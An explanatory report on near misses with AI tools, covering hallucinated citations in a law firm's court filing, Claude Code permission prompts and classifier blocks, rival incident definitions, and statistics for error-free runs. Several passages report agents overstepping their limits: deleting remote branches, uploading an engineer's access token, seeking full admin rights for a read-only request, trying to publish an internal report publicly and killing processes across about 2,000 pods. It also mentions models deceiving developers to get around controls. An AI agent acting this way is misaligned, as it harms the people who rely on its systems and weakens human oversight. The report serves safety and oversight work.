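# Near misses and trust in AI tools: what incident logs should record

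## Background: AI tools, the people who check them, and the records they leave

AI tools are programs built on large language models, which produce text or computer code in response to written instructions. Lawyers use them to draft court filings, and programmers use them to write and repair software. Many of these tools only produce text, but an AI agent also takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and uses the result of one step to choose the next. All of these systems make errors, and in many workplaces the main protection is a reviewer, a person who checks the output or approves the action before it takes effect.

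Many errors do no harm, because the reviewer catches them or because nothing happens to depend on them. An error that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Near misses are much of the evidence users have about how a tool fails, but this evidence is easily lost when the reviewer corrects a draft without recording the error.

### Accepting a drafted document

Legal drafting is a good setting for studying how people accept AI drafts, because courts publish some of the resulting errors. The practice is also growing fast. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. In that sample, AI-generated text, as identified by a detector, rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026.

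A lawyer usually gives the tool the facts and a request, receives a draft, corrects it and files it under a signature. In April 2026 this process failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the oldest law firms in the United States. The firm had filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case concerning the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and a partner, Andrew Dietderich, had to write to the judge to apologise for errors in it. According to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), the firm's own list of errors had around three dozen entries over three pages. Some were passages that the motion attributed to real cases but that seem to have been invented, which lawyers and engineers call hallucinations.

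People had several chances to catch them. The lawyer who received the draft could have looked up each case, and the firm has a separate review of legal citations. Dietderich conceded that both protections had failed. In the letter, which Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy and that the citation review "did not identify the inaccurate citations generated by AI". The review also missed other errors, which appear to have been at least partly human. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors only after the motion was before the court, and Above the Law estimates that Sullivan & Cromwell's clients lost a couple of weeks. If a junior lawyer had found the same passages the evening before filing, the incident would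 have been a near miss, and the firm probably would not have needed to write the letter.

Williams contrasts errors of commission, such as a false citation, with errors of omission, such as leaving out a controlling precedent. A reviewer can look up a false citation, but nothing in the draft shows that a precedent is missing, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the research that the tool was meant to save. Even a careful reviewer will therefore catch errors of commission much more often than errors of omission.

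### Approving an agent's commands

A developer working with an agent makes smaller decisions, and many more of them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, gives an example. Before the agent runs a command, the screen shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a question asking whether to proceed. The developer can approve once, approve and stop further prompts for commands of that form, hand approvals to an automatic check, or refuse. A developer who refuses can add a comment, which the software passes to the agent as the reason.

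The best time to catch an error is while the prompt is on the screen, by comparing the command with the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own offices. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control of the account. A command like that can be well formed, so only a reader who remembers that the request was for read-only access will see the problem. In this case, an automatic classifier blocked the attempt.

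An agent does much of its work without asking for approval. Claude Code normally does not ask before running commands that only list or display files. When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the software typically saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same code repository, so one click can approve many later commands that nobody will review. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions for most individual and small-team subscribers have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a classifier judges each action instead of the user approving actions one by one. The software returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend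 on.

### What a log holds

A log is the stored, time-stamped record of what an AI tool and its users did, including all uses in which nothing went wrong. A transcript is the part of the log that covers one session. It contains the instructions, the outputs, the tool calls (the commands and requests an agent issues) and their results.

Claude Code writes transcripts by default. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude directory* lists their contents as file contents, command output, pasted text and, in some cases, the standing instructions the software sent to the model. Engineers who build monitoring software treat these files as the fullest record available. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* describes them as holding the person's prompts, the assistant's prose, and tool inputs and results in full.

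Such a complete record is also a security risk, because the files are unencrypted plain text and any password that appears in a command's output will also appear in the transcript. Users can switch the recording off. If they leave it on, the software deletes most transcripts after 30 days unless someone changes the setting, so if an error is discovered in the sixth week, the transcript that would explain it has usually been deleted.

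By contrast, an incident report such as Dietderich's letter exists because someone chose to write it after the event. Later accounts build on the first, such as OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents with a short AI-generated summary. Even after this publicity, The Star reported that it was unclear which AI tool had produced the errors, which a log of the drafting session would have shown.

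The larger weakness of reports is that they cover only events that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions on invented material. With some exceptions, it includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and Charlotin states that it does not cover the wider set of fake citations. Williams puts its size in 2026 at more than 2,293 cases. These cases are enough to show that the problem is real, but they cannot give an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings in which the tool's citations were correct or those in which a reviewer removed the false ones in time. A log that includes uneventful use supplies the total needed to calculate that rate.

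Reports do contain information that logs lack. A drafting tool's log would show that a lawyer took the draft, but not a colleague's later review on paper, which Dietderich's letter covers. Some of the most important moments leave little trace in either kind of record. Under a model rule that New York judges may adopt, a signature on a filing certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted content, but the signature itself proves only that someone signed. A click on "Yes" in a permission prompt proves about as much, and other evidence is needed to show how much time and attention went into it.

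### Trust, reliance and calibration

People often use "trust" both for what someone thinks of a tool and for what they do with it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work on AI builds on, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose if it goes badly. Reliance is behaviour, which with an AI tool means accepting, checking, changing or rejecting an output.

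How much people rely on a tool depends on their trust in it, but also on other factors, such as how much time they have. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Time pressure can also make people rely on a tool they distrust, as when a sceptical lawyer with a filing due at midnight accepts a draft without reading it.

Surveys give some idea of how much trust in AI and reliance on it can differ. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 46% of people worldwide are willing to trust AI systems. At work, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% are making mistakes because of AI, though these figures are only loosely comparable with the first, which covers the general public. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* summarises a similar result from a 2025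 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, in which 84% used or planned to use AI tools while 46% did not trust their accuracy. Such distrust is not necessarily a problem, since a developer who distrusts a tool and checks all its work is behaving sensibly.

Behaviour is a better starting point than trust for measuring the problem. Sullivan & Cromwell trained its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Outsiders can see that verification failed, but they can't tell how much the lawyers trusted the tool. Williams finds that the legal duties also refer to verification and hardly ever to trust, because law regulates conduct. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also treats overreliance as an act, giving the example of a programmer who accepts generated code that contains a security flaw.

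Trust still matters, because it shapes how much people check when no one is making them. What counts is whether it fits the tool. Lee and See call this fit calibration, "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Trust can miss on either side:

- Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.
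- Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up part of the benefit the machines could have brought.

How carefully a person should check an AI tool's output depends on the stakes as well as the tool's error rate. An error rate that justifies giving an internal memo only a quick glance does not justify doing the same with a court filing. A workable test of over-trust is therefore whether a person checks less than the error rate and the stakes warrant.

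Calibration also has to be specific to the task. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the strengths and weaknesses of particular functions instead of staying at one level for the whole system. A developer may be right to approve an agent's test runs almost without looking, but wrong to approve a command that changes access rights with so little review.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) objects that trust can be compared with reliability only if someone can say which outputs were correct. It gives the example of a hiker who follows an AI tool's advice to take the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is hurt. Whether the advice was correct depends on what the hiker needed, which no one had settled. The objection is strong for open-ended advice on careers or strategy, but much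 weaker for outputs that can be checked, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a command grants more access than the user asked for. Most of the evidence on near misses comes from tasks with checkable outputs.

### Why a good tool is hard to judge

Users of a poor tool quickly learn what its errors look like. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. At those rates, a lawyer who checked the answers would usually find an error within the first ten questions. As a tool improves, its users see fewer errors to learn from. Suppose it makes an error in 5 of every 1,000 drafts, and the reviewer catches four out of five errors. Someone who reviews 200 drafts then has about a 45% chance of never seeing an error. That person has no examples of the errors the tool still makes, and can't tell from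 experience whether the rate is 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000, or whether the next error will be a misspelt name or an invented precedent.

A record that shows few errors can also mean that reviewers are missing many. The number of errors people see depends on the error rate, which is the share of uses in which the tool makes an error, and the catch rate, which is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices in time. Suppose two offices each produce 1,000 drafts. In the first, the tool makes 5 errors and the reviewers catch 4. In the second, the tool makes 50 errors and the reviewers, who have stopped reading closely, also catch 4. The two offices may think equally highly of their tools, although the first has missed 1 error and the second has missed 46. Their records will look the same until some of the missed errors come back as complaints.

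Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure to suggest that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, particularly given how often users reject plans, but most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too.

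Williams argues that to know how far to rely on a tool, people need to know how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. Users of legal AI can't look this up, because no body of evidence covers all of it. The existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how severe the failures were or how likely someone was to catch them.

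People who depend on these tools have to learn about them from their own use, which raises three questions. What can they conclude about a tool's reliability from a near miss, or from a long run without one? What signs of over-trust appear in the way people work before it leads to harm? What must a log record so that people can answer the first two questions?

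## What counts as a near miss

To learn from near misses, people first have to agree on which events to count. Researchers and lawmakers have published several definitions, which differ on basic points, such as whether to include an error that a safeguard stopped. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveys these definitions and lists the boundary between a near miss and a realised incident as an open problem.

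A broad definition of a near miss works best for a log of AI use. A near miss is an error or unintended action that could have caused harm but did not, either because a safeguard stopped it or by luck. An event that did cause harm is a harm event, and "incident" covers both.

### Four steps from hazard to harm

The closest published match comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a paper that the research organisation RAND published. It sorts problems by how near they have come to causing harm:

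- A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm.
- A situation is a hazard in an environment where it could do so, such as a model with dangerous capabilities that the public can use.
- A near miss is an event in which harm was possible but did not follow, "generally due to some circumstances beyond the system's control".
- A harm event is an event in which the system did cause harm.

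An AI agent's ability to delete database records is a hazard. When a company connects the agent to its live customer database, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent then issues a command to delete the wrong records and an engineer cancels it, the company has had a near miss. If nobody cancels the command and the records are lost, that is a harm event.

Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are conditions, and reserve "incidents" for events. People have to look for issues, for example by testing the system or auditing its permissions, whereas incidents happen during use and can leave traces in a log. The difference between a hazard and a situation rarely matters in a log of a tool already in use, so "hazard" can cover both.

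Their definition is too wide for a log because it includes deliberate misuse. In their example of a near miss, an AI system makes a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms remove it before it spreads. A regulator would want to know about that event, but the system did what its user asked, so the event is little evidence of how often the tool makes mistakes. A definition for judging reliability should therefore require an error or an unintended action.

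### How the rival definitions differ

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same words differently. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and harm to property includes an organisation's financial and reputational losses. They call an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an "AI hazard", and they explicitly include near misses in that category. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) keep both definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which presents a framework meant for use across countries.

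This works for sorting news reports but is a poor fit for a log. An agent that holds a dangerous permission and an agent that has just tried to use it would both be "AI hazards", so the label would not show whether anything had happened yet.

An earlier OECD paper, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (2023), had a separate term for near misses but defined it narrowly. Its working definition covers events in which harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". Its example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction but harms nobody. This definition makes some sense, because when a safeguard stops an error as designed, the tool and the safeguard together have worked. But someone who wants to know how reliable the tool is without the safeguard needs a record of those errors too.

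The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law for organisations that provide important services, includes both kinds. Article 6(5) defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but "was successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". The last five words cover lucky escapes. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti, 2025) quotes the article only as far as "successfully prevented" and mistakenly interprets near misses as false alarms. A near miss is a dangerous event that happened to do no harm, whereas a false alarm is a warning about something harmless.

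NIS2 covers only threats to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data and of the services that depend on it. An invented citation in a legal draft threatens none of these in the ordinary sense.

The table applies the four definitions to five events. The car example comes from the OECD, and the other placements follow from the wording of each definition.

| Event | Wei and Heim | OECD, 2023 working definition | Perset and Aranda | NIS2 |
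|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in live use holds a permission it does not need | Situation | Hazard | AI hazard | Neither near miss nor incident |
| A self-driving car fails to stop at a junction and harms nobody | Near miss | Near miss | AI hazard | Outside the law's subject |
| Software blocks an agent's command to shut down a live service | Near miss | Not a near miss | AI hazard | Near miss |
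| A lawyer removes an invented citation before filing | Near miss | Not a near miss | AI hazard | Outside the law's subject |
| A filing with invented citations costs a client money | Harm event | AI incident | AI incident | Outside the law's subject |

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly leave out near misses. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, defined a serious incident as one that led to certain grave harms, or that "might have led or might lead" to them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the final Act covers only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, includes one kind of event even if it harmed no one. In such an event, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted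 the same definition. Under NIS2, organisations may report near misses but do not have to.

A company that recorded only what these laws require it to report would therefore omit nearly all its near misses. Public databases have broader criteria. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of "near harm" events. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts potential harm, but only from events that become public, which excludes errors that a lawyer corrects privately.

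### Safeguard or luck

A log should record whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm, because the two call for different responses. When a safeguard stops an error, people learn that the tool can fail in that way and that the protection worked at least once. A company might then keep the safeguard and correct the tool's instructions. If only luck prevented the harm, the same error may do damage next time, so the company needs to add a safeguard as well as correct the instructions.

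Counting caught errors and harmless escaped errors together also distorts the catch rate. Suppose a team learns of 11 errors in a month. Reviewers caught 8 (73%), 2 went out but did no harm, and 1 cost a client money. If the log shows only "10 near misses, 1 harm event", a manager could easily conclude that reviewers caught 10 (91%). Both percentages are probably too high, since the team doesn't know about the errors that nobody noticed.

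It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard or chance stopped an error. For example, a colleague walking past a desk might notice a wrong total on the screen. A person caught the error, but nobody had planned for that. A reasonable test is whether the same thing would probably stop the next error of this kind. A compulsory citation check has a fair chance of doing so and counts as a safeguard, while a passing colleague does not. The log should therefore record what stopped the error and whether it was part of the normal process.

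The log entry should also name the protections that failed before the error was caught. At Sullivan & Cromwell, the lawyers' own checks and the separate citation review both failed. If the citation review had worked, the event would have been a near miss, but the lawyers would still have let dozens of errors through. An entry that read only "stopped by citation review" would leave out the lawyers' failure.

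Wei and Heim's phrase "circumstances beyond the system's control" does not distinguish deliberate safeguards, such as a platform's policy of removing deepfakes, from luck. It fits less well when the safeguard is part of the same product as the agent, although the word "generally" allows for such cases.

### Hard cases

A lawyer who finds an invented citation in an AI tool's draft before filing it has caught a near miss, because the false citation would have gone to the court without that check. It counts even though checking drafts is ordinary work. If offices left out every error that ordinary checking catches, the tools used by the most careful reviewers would appear faultless in their records.

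If a wrong figure is sent out but nobody uses it, it is a near miss by luck, at least for now. A client who ignored the figure in March may rely on it in June, and the near miss then becomes a harm event. The sender may also be wrong that nobody used it, since often they know only that nobody has complained. The log entry therefore needs an editable status and the date someone last checked it.

An error that nobody notices can still be a near miss, because the definition depends only on what happened. Nobody can record it until someone finds it, which may happen months later if the log keeps full transcripts. The number of near misses on record is therefore a minimum, and it can rise because reviewers are paying more attention or because the tool has got worse.

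An answer that is right for the wrong reason is harder to classify. Suppose a court rule sets a deadline and moves it to Monday if it falls on a weekend. The tool counts from the wrong day and gets Sunday instead of Saturday. Both dates move to Monday, so the tool still gives the right deadline. Acting on that deadline could not harm anyone, so this is not a near miss in the ordinary sense. But if the tool regularly counts from the wrong day, it will eventually give a wrong deadline. The error is best labelled a hazard, and someone should test the tool with other dates. If the tool's explanation also went to a client, that explanation is a separate error and needs its own entry.

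### Actions that took effect and actions that software blocked

The remaining hard case is one in which a program automatically blocks an agent's harmful action. Anthropic has published examples from its own offices, but some of the actions went through.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one entry, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work on a shared code server). In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to an internal computing cluster. Both actions took effect. A third agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. The article does not report whether any of them took effect.

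It also doesn't report whether anyone lost work or misused the token, so a reader can't tell whether these were near misses or harm events. If the deleted branches held the only copy of someone's work, deleting them was a harm event. If they were obsolete, as branches often are, it was a near miss by luck. A log therefore needs to record separately whether the action took effect and whether harm followed.

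In August 2026 Anthropic published three cases in which a classifier blocked the action before it took effect. One was the attempt, described earlier, to use an over-broad cloud role. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the third, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The attempted publication and the mass kill are clear near misses, but the attempt to use the cloud role is a less clear case.

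Someone compiling a list from the earlier article could count one of these events twice, as both a completed action and a near miss. The article also contains examples that Anthropic adapted from its log to show what the classifier should block. In one, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent issues a command to delete remote ones. This appears to be the deletion that took effect, presented as one the classifier would now block.

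A block is also weak evidence of a near miss until someone has looked at the command, because the software sometimes blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 25 harmless actions would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the software is useful. That may well be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure if sessions are about that long and the error rate is similar. If a log counts blocks as near misses, a person needs to examine at least a sample of them.

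### When a corrected error is worth recording as a near miss

The main objection to a broad definition is that it would count every corrected typo as a near miss. Almost any error could harm someone under some circumstances, and a reviewer who had to write up each one would soon stop reporting them. Wei and Heim warn that a reporting system with too low a threshold can fill up with reports of doubtful value. They also cite a medical estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events.

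The objection has merit, but it supports setting a threshold rather than narrowing the definition. The threshold should depend on how serious the harm could have been and how easily people could have reversed it. Anthropic combined the two in a scale it used to grade harm in agents' sessions. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

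Near misses are harder to grade than incidents that caused harm, because the grader has to estimate harm that did not happen. Even a misspelt word could lead to disaster in some imagined scenario, so it helps to ask what would probably have happened if the next step had gone ahead as usual. The grader should also disregard the harmless outcome, since people tend to judge a risky event more leniently when it turns out well.

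A workable rule is to record an error as a near miss if it could plausibly have caused serious harm, or lesser harm that would have been hard to undo. A wrong digit in a bank account number counts because the payment may be impossible to recover, while a misspelt street name in an internal memo does not, even though both errors are equally easy to correct.

Errors below the threshold should stay in the log as ordinary corrections, and the error rate has to include them. Nobody needs to investigate them one by one. But Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so if reviewers correct the same small error fifty times, someone should find out why.

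An office should also agree in advance on examples of near misses. A law firm might decide that an invented case, a wrong deadline or a wrong party always counts. Otherwise busy people will tend to decide that their own errors don't quite count. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that exploited unclear reporting rules by denying that defects existed, including one that later recalled vehicles for the defect it had denied.

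A log also needs a rule for counting near misses. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and leave the question open. The simplest rule is to count each output or action that someone could have stopped as one near miss, and to note how many errors it contained. A draft with thirty invented citations is then one near miss with thirty errors, and the attempted kill across 2,000 pods is one near miss.

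The over-broad cloud role is a borderline case for the threshold. The agent's choice was clearly unintended, because the request was for read-only access to billing data. If the classifier had let it through, someone would have held far more access than they needed. That is a hazard, but harm would have required a second event, such as a mistaken deletion or a stolen password. A strict reader could say that the classifier prevented a hazard and that no near miss took place.

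The potential severity, however, is a reason to count the event as a near miss. Full administrative control of a cloud account could allow someone to delete or expose nearly everything in it, which would score 7 or more on Anthropic's scale. The harm would be only partly reversible. An administrator can withdraw a role in minutes, but only after noticing it, and a person who had asked for read-only access would have little reason to check. Withdrawing the role also would not undo an earlier leak. On balance, the event passes the threshold, and the log should record it as a near miss that a safeguard stopped. The same mistake in a test account with no real data would have been an ordinary correction.

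## What near misses and error-free runs show about reliability

Using an AI tool many times without seeing an error puts an upper limit on its error rate. The limit is higher if the user may have missed some errors. Near misses show what kinds of error the tool makes, which an error-free run does not, but the number of recorded near misses is easy to misread.

### How low an error-free run can put the error rate

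If every use of a tool has the same chance of an error, e, and no use affects another, the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − e)^n. A tool with an error rate of 5% would get through 300 uses without an error about once in 5 million attempts. With an error rate of 1%, it would do so about 5% of the time, and with 0.1%, about 74% of the time. An error-free run of 300 uses therefore all but rules out an error rate of 5%, is fairly strong evidence against 1%, and is hardly any evidence against 0.1%.

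After n independent uses without an error, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the error rate, e, at the value that would produce such a run only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, so the limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. By this rule, it takes 300 error-free uses to support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%, and 30,000 to support a claim that it is below about 1 in 10,000.

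The rule is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They state it for series of more than 30 patients. In shorter runs the approximation is a little too high. After 10 error-free uses, it puts the upper limit at 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

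Few users will collect enough error-free uses to show that serious errors are very rare. An office that produces 20 drafts a day, 250 days a year, would need six years to reach 30,000 drafts, and the vendor would probably replace the model several times in that period.

Calculating the chance that the error rate is below the limit requires a prior, which states how likely each error rate seemed before the run began. The rule doesn't use a prior, so its 95% is not that chance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, argues for building the prior from whatever is already known, because different priors that are all meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 300 clean uses, the average estimate of the error rate is 0.33% with one common neutral prior and 0.17% with another. If an earlier trial of the same tool had found 4 errors in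 1,000 drafts, a simple way to use it is to pool the two records, giving 4 errors in 1,300 drafts. The clean run would then have lowered the estimate only from 0.40% to 0.31%.

The paper also warns that a cautious upper limit can distort later calculations that use it. A manager who mistook the 1% limit for a forecast would expect 100 errors in the next 10,000 drafts, although the pooled record suggests about 31.

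A single error in n uses raises the 95% upper limit on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Over 300 uses, that is a rise from 1% to 1.6%. Someone who then abandons the tool as "unreliable" is reacting to a modest change in the evidence. The nature of the error may still be a good reason to stop, for example if an agent tried to delete live data.

### When the rule's assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the user notices every error. If the user catches only a fraction q of errors, the chance that they see an error in a given use is e × q. A clean run of n uses then limits e × q to about 3/n, and so limits e to about 3/(n × q). At a catch rate of 0.2, the same 300 uses support only "under 5%", which is the limit 60 uses would support if the user caught every error. If users approve outputs without reading them, q is close to zero and even a very long clean run is almost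 no evidence that the tool is reliable.

A clean run does not show the catch rate, so an office has to measure it separately, for instance by giving reviewers work with planted errors. Without that measurement, any limit quoted for the error rate depends on a guess. After 300 clean uses, guessing a catch rate of 0.8 gives a limit of 1.25%, but if the catch rate is really 0.2, the limit should be 5%.

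O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an excerpt from a business statistics textbook, also requires that the events be independent and that their probability stay constant. Work with AI tools often violates both requirements. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a session may carry the mistake into every later step. If a developer's 300 clean actions came from 15 sessions, they may be closer to 15 independent trials than to 300. Fifteen clean sessions support only the claim that fewer than about 18% of sessions contain an error. Similarly, 300 letters that follow one template mostly test the same few abilities.

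A new model version breaks the assumption of a constant error probability. If a developer has 300 clean uses of the old version and 60 of the new one, the direct evidence supports only an error rate under 5% for the new version. The older run is still relevant because successive versions often have much in common, but it can't show how similar these two are. An update can lower the overall error rate and still introduce an error that the previous version never made.

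Evidence of reliability can go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, warns that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks because of changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it. The same changes also make a company's private record of good results outdated, probably with less warning, because nobody has written down the conditions under which it held.

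A new kind of task also weakens the evidence, which users can easily overlook when all the work goes through the same tool. If a law firm's 300 clean uses consist of 290 summaries and 10 calculations of court deadlines, the firm could fairly say that the error rate for that mixture of work is "under 1%". The 10 clean uses for deadlines support only "under 26%" for that task. If the firm starts to use the tool mainly for deadlines, the 1% figure no longer applies to its mixture of work.

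### Do near misses outnumber harm events?

Since clean runs provide little evidence about rare errors, safety specialists in many industries study near misses. The case for this depends on three premises. Near misses have to be more frequent than harm events, so that people can learn before anyone gets hurt. They have to share causes with harm events, so that removing the causes of one also prevents the other. And the recorded near misses have to be representative of those that occurred.

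The best-known evidence on how often accidents cause injury comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance specialist who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a disabling injury. Safety trainers still draw these numbers as a triangle. Wright (2002) traces the history in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*.

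Later studies found the same general pattern but very different numbers. Bird analysed more than 1.7 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at 600 incidents with no visible damage, 30 with property damage and 10 minor injuries for every serious injury. Skiba, using West German records, estimated 70,000 near accidents for each fatal accident. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

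Wright considers it natural that the ratios differ, because each kind of work has its own. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between. An AI tool has no inherent ratio, because the share of its errors that ends in harm depends on who checks the output and what happens to it next. An office therefore has no sound basis for using a ratio from another office, let alone one from a 1920s factory.

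Heinrich's own figures are also impossible to check. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that attempts to find the original research failed. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he and his co-author had to rely entirely on the earlier editions. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also noted in an earlier book that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation.

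Manuele also rejects the conclusion, which many people drew from the triangle, that cutting the number of accidents will cut severe injuries by the same proportion. Evidence that Wright collects supports a weaker version. US National Safety Council figures over about 40 years show the frequency of injuries falling by 80% and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities by 67%. In oil industry figures, the correlation with deaths was 0.66 for injuries that led to time off work and 0.47 for injuries that led only to lighter duties, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The companies did not all define these injuries in the same way, which may have weakened the correlations.

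The largest study, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), used records from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. A mine that had more nonfatal incidents in one year was more likely to have a fatal accident the next, though the link was weaker for milder incidents. Whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers sorted injuries by severity.

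This is good evidence that small incidents can serve as a warning. It doesn't prove that removing them prevents deaths, because poor management could cause both. American mines must also by law report certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. Few offices have a comparable list for AI errors, and a count that depends on what each person thinks is worth mentioning will probably be a weaker predictor.

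### Do they have the same causes?

The ratio of small accidents to large ones does not show what causes them. Wright argues that much of the debate has confused the ratio with the question of causes, and uses the term "common cause hypothesis" for the claim that near misses and accidents share causes.

Heinrich proposed in 1931 that minor and serious injuries have the same causes, after classifying 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself and with only one cause assigned to each. The 1980 edition of his book rejected the idea. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for 13% of the deaths and permanent total disabilities and almost none of the lesser injuries. A factory that studied only its minor injuries would therefore have learned very little about electrocution.

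Wright tested the hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company: 17 that caused death or injury, 25 that caused damage and 198 near misses. She assigned 750 causes in total, using a list of 21 possible causes that ranged from lapses of attention to equipment design. She compared each cause's share across the three levels of severity and found no statistically significant difference for 18 of the 21.

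The remaining three made up a larger share of the causes of death and injury than of near misses:

- Knowledge-based errors, in which someone reasons from a wrong or incomplete understanding, made up 10% of the causes of death and injury and 2% of the causes of near misses.
- Inadequate training made up 8% and 0.7%.
- Faulty procedures made up 17% and 7%.

Wright calls this "qualified support" for the hypothesis, which seems about right. With only 17 incidents in the most serious group, the test could easily have missed real differences, so the 18 similar causes are weaker evidence than they look. The three differences are uncertain too, because managers investigated the serious incidents, whereas drivers reported the near misses voluntarily and were interviewed by Wright. Managers may be more inclined to blame training and procedures, and people often don't recognise their own knowledge-based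 errors.

Other studies disagree on whether near misses and accidents have the same causes. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same patterns of causes in near misses and accidents in which trains passed signals at danger on Dutch railways. Yorio and Moore cite an earlier paper by Wright and van der Schaaf as support for common causes, but they also cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different ones.

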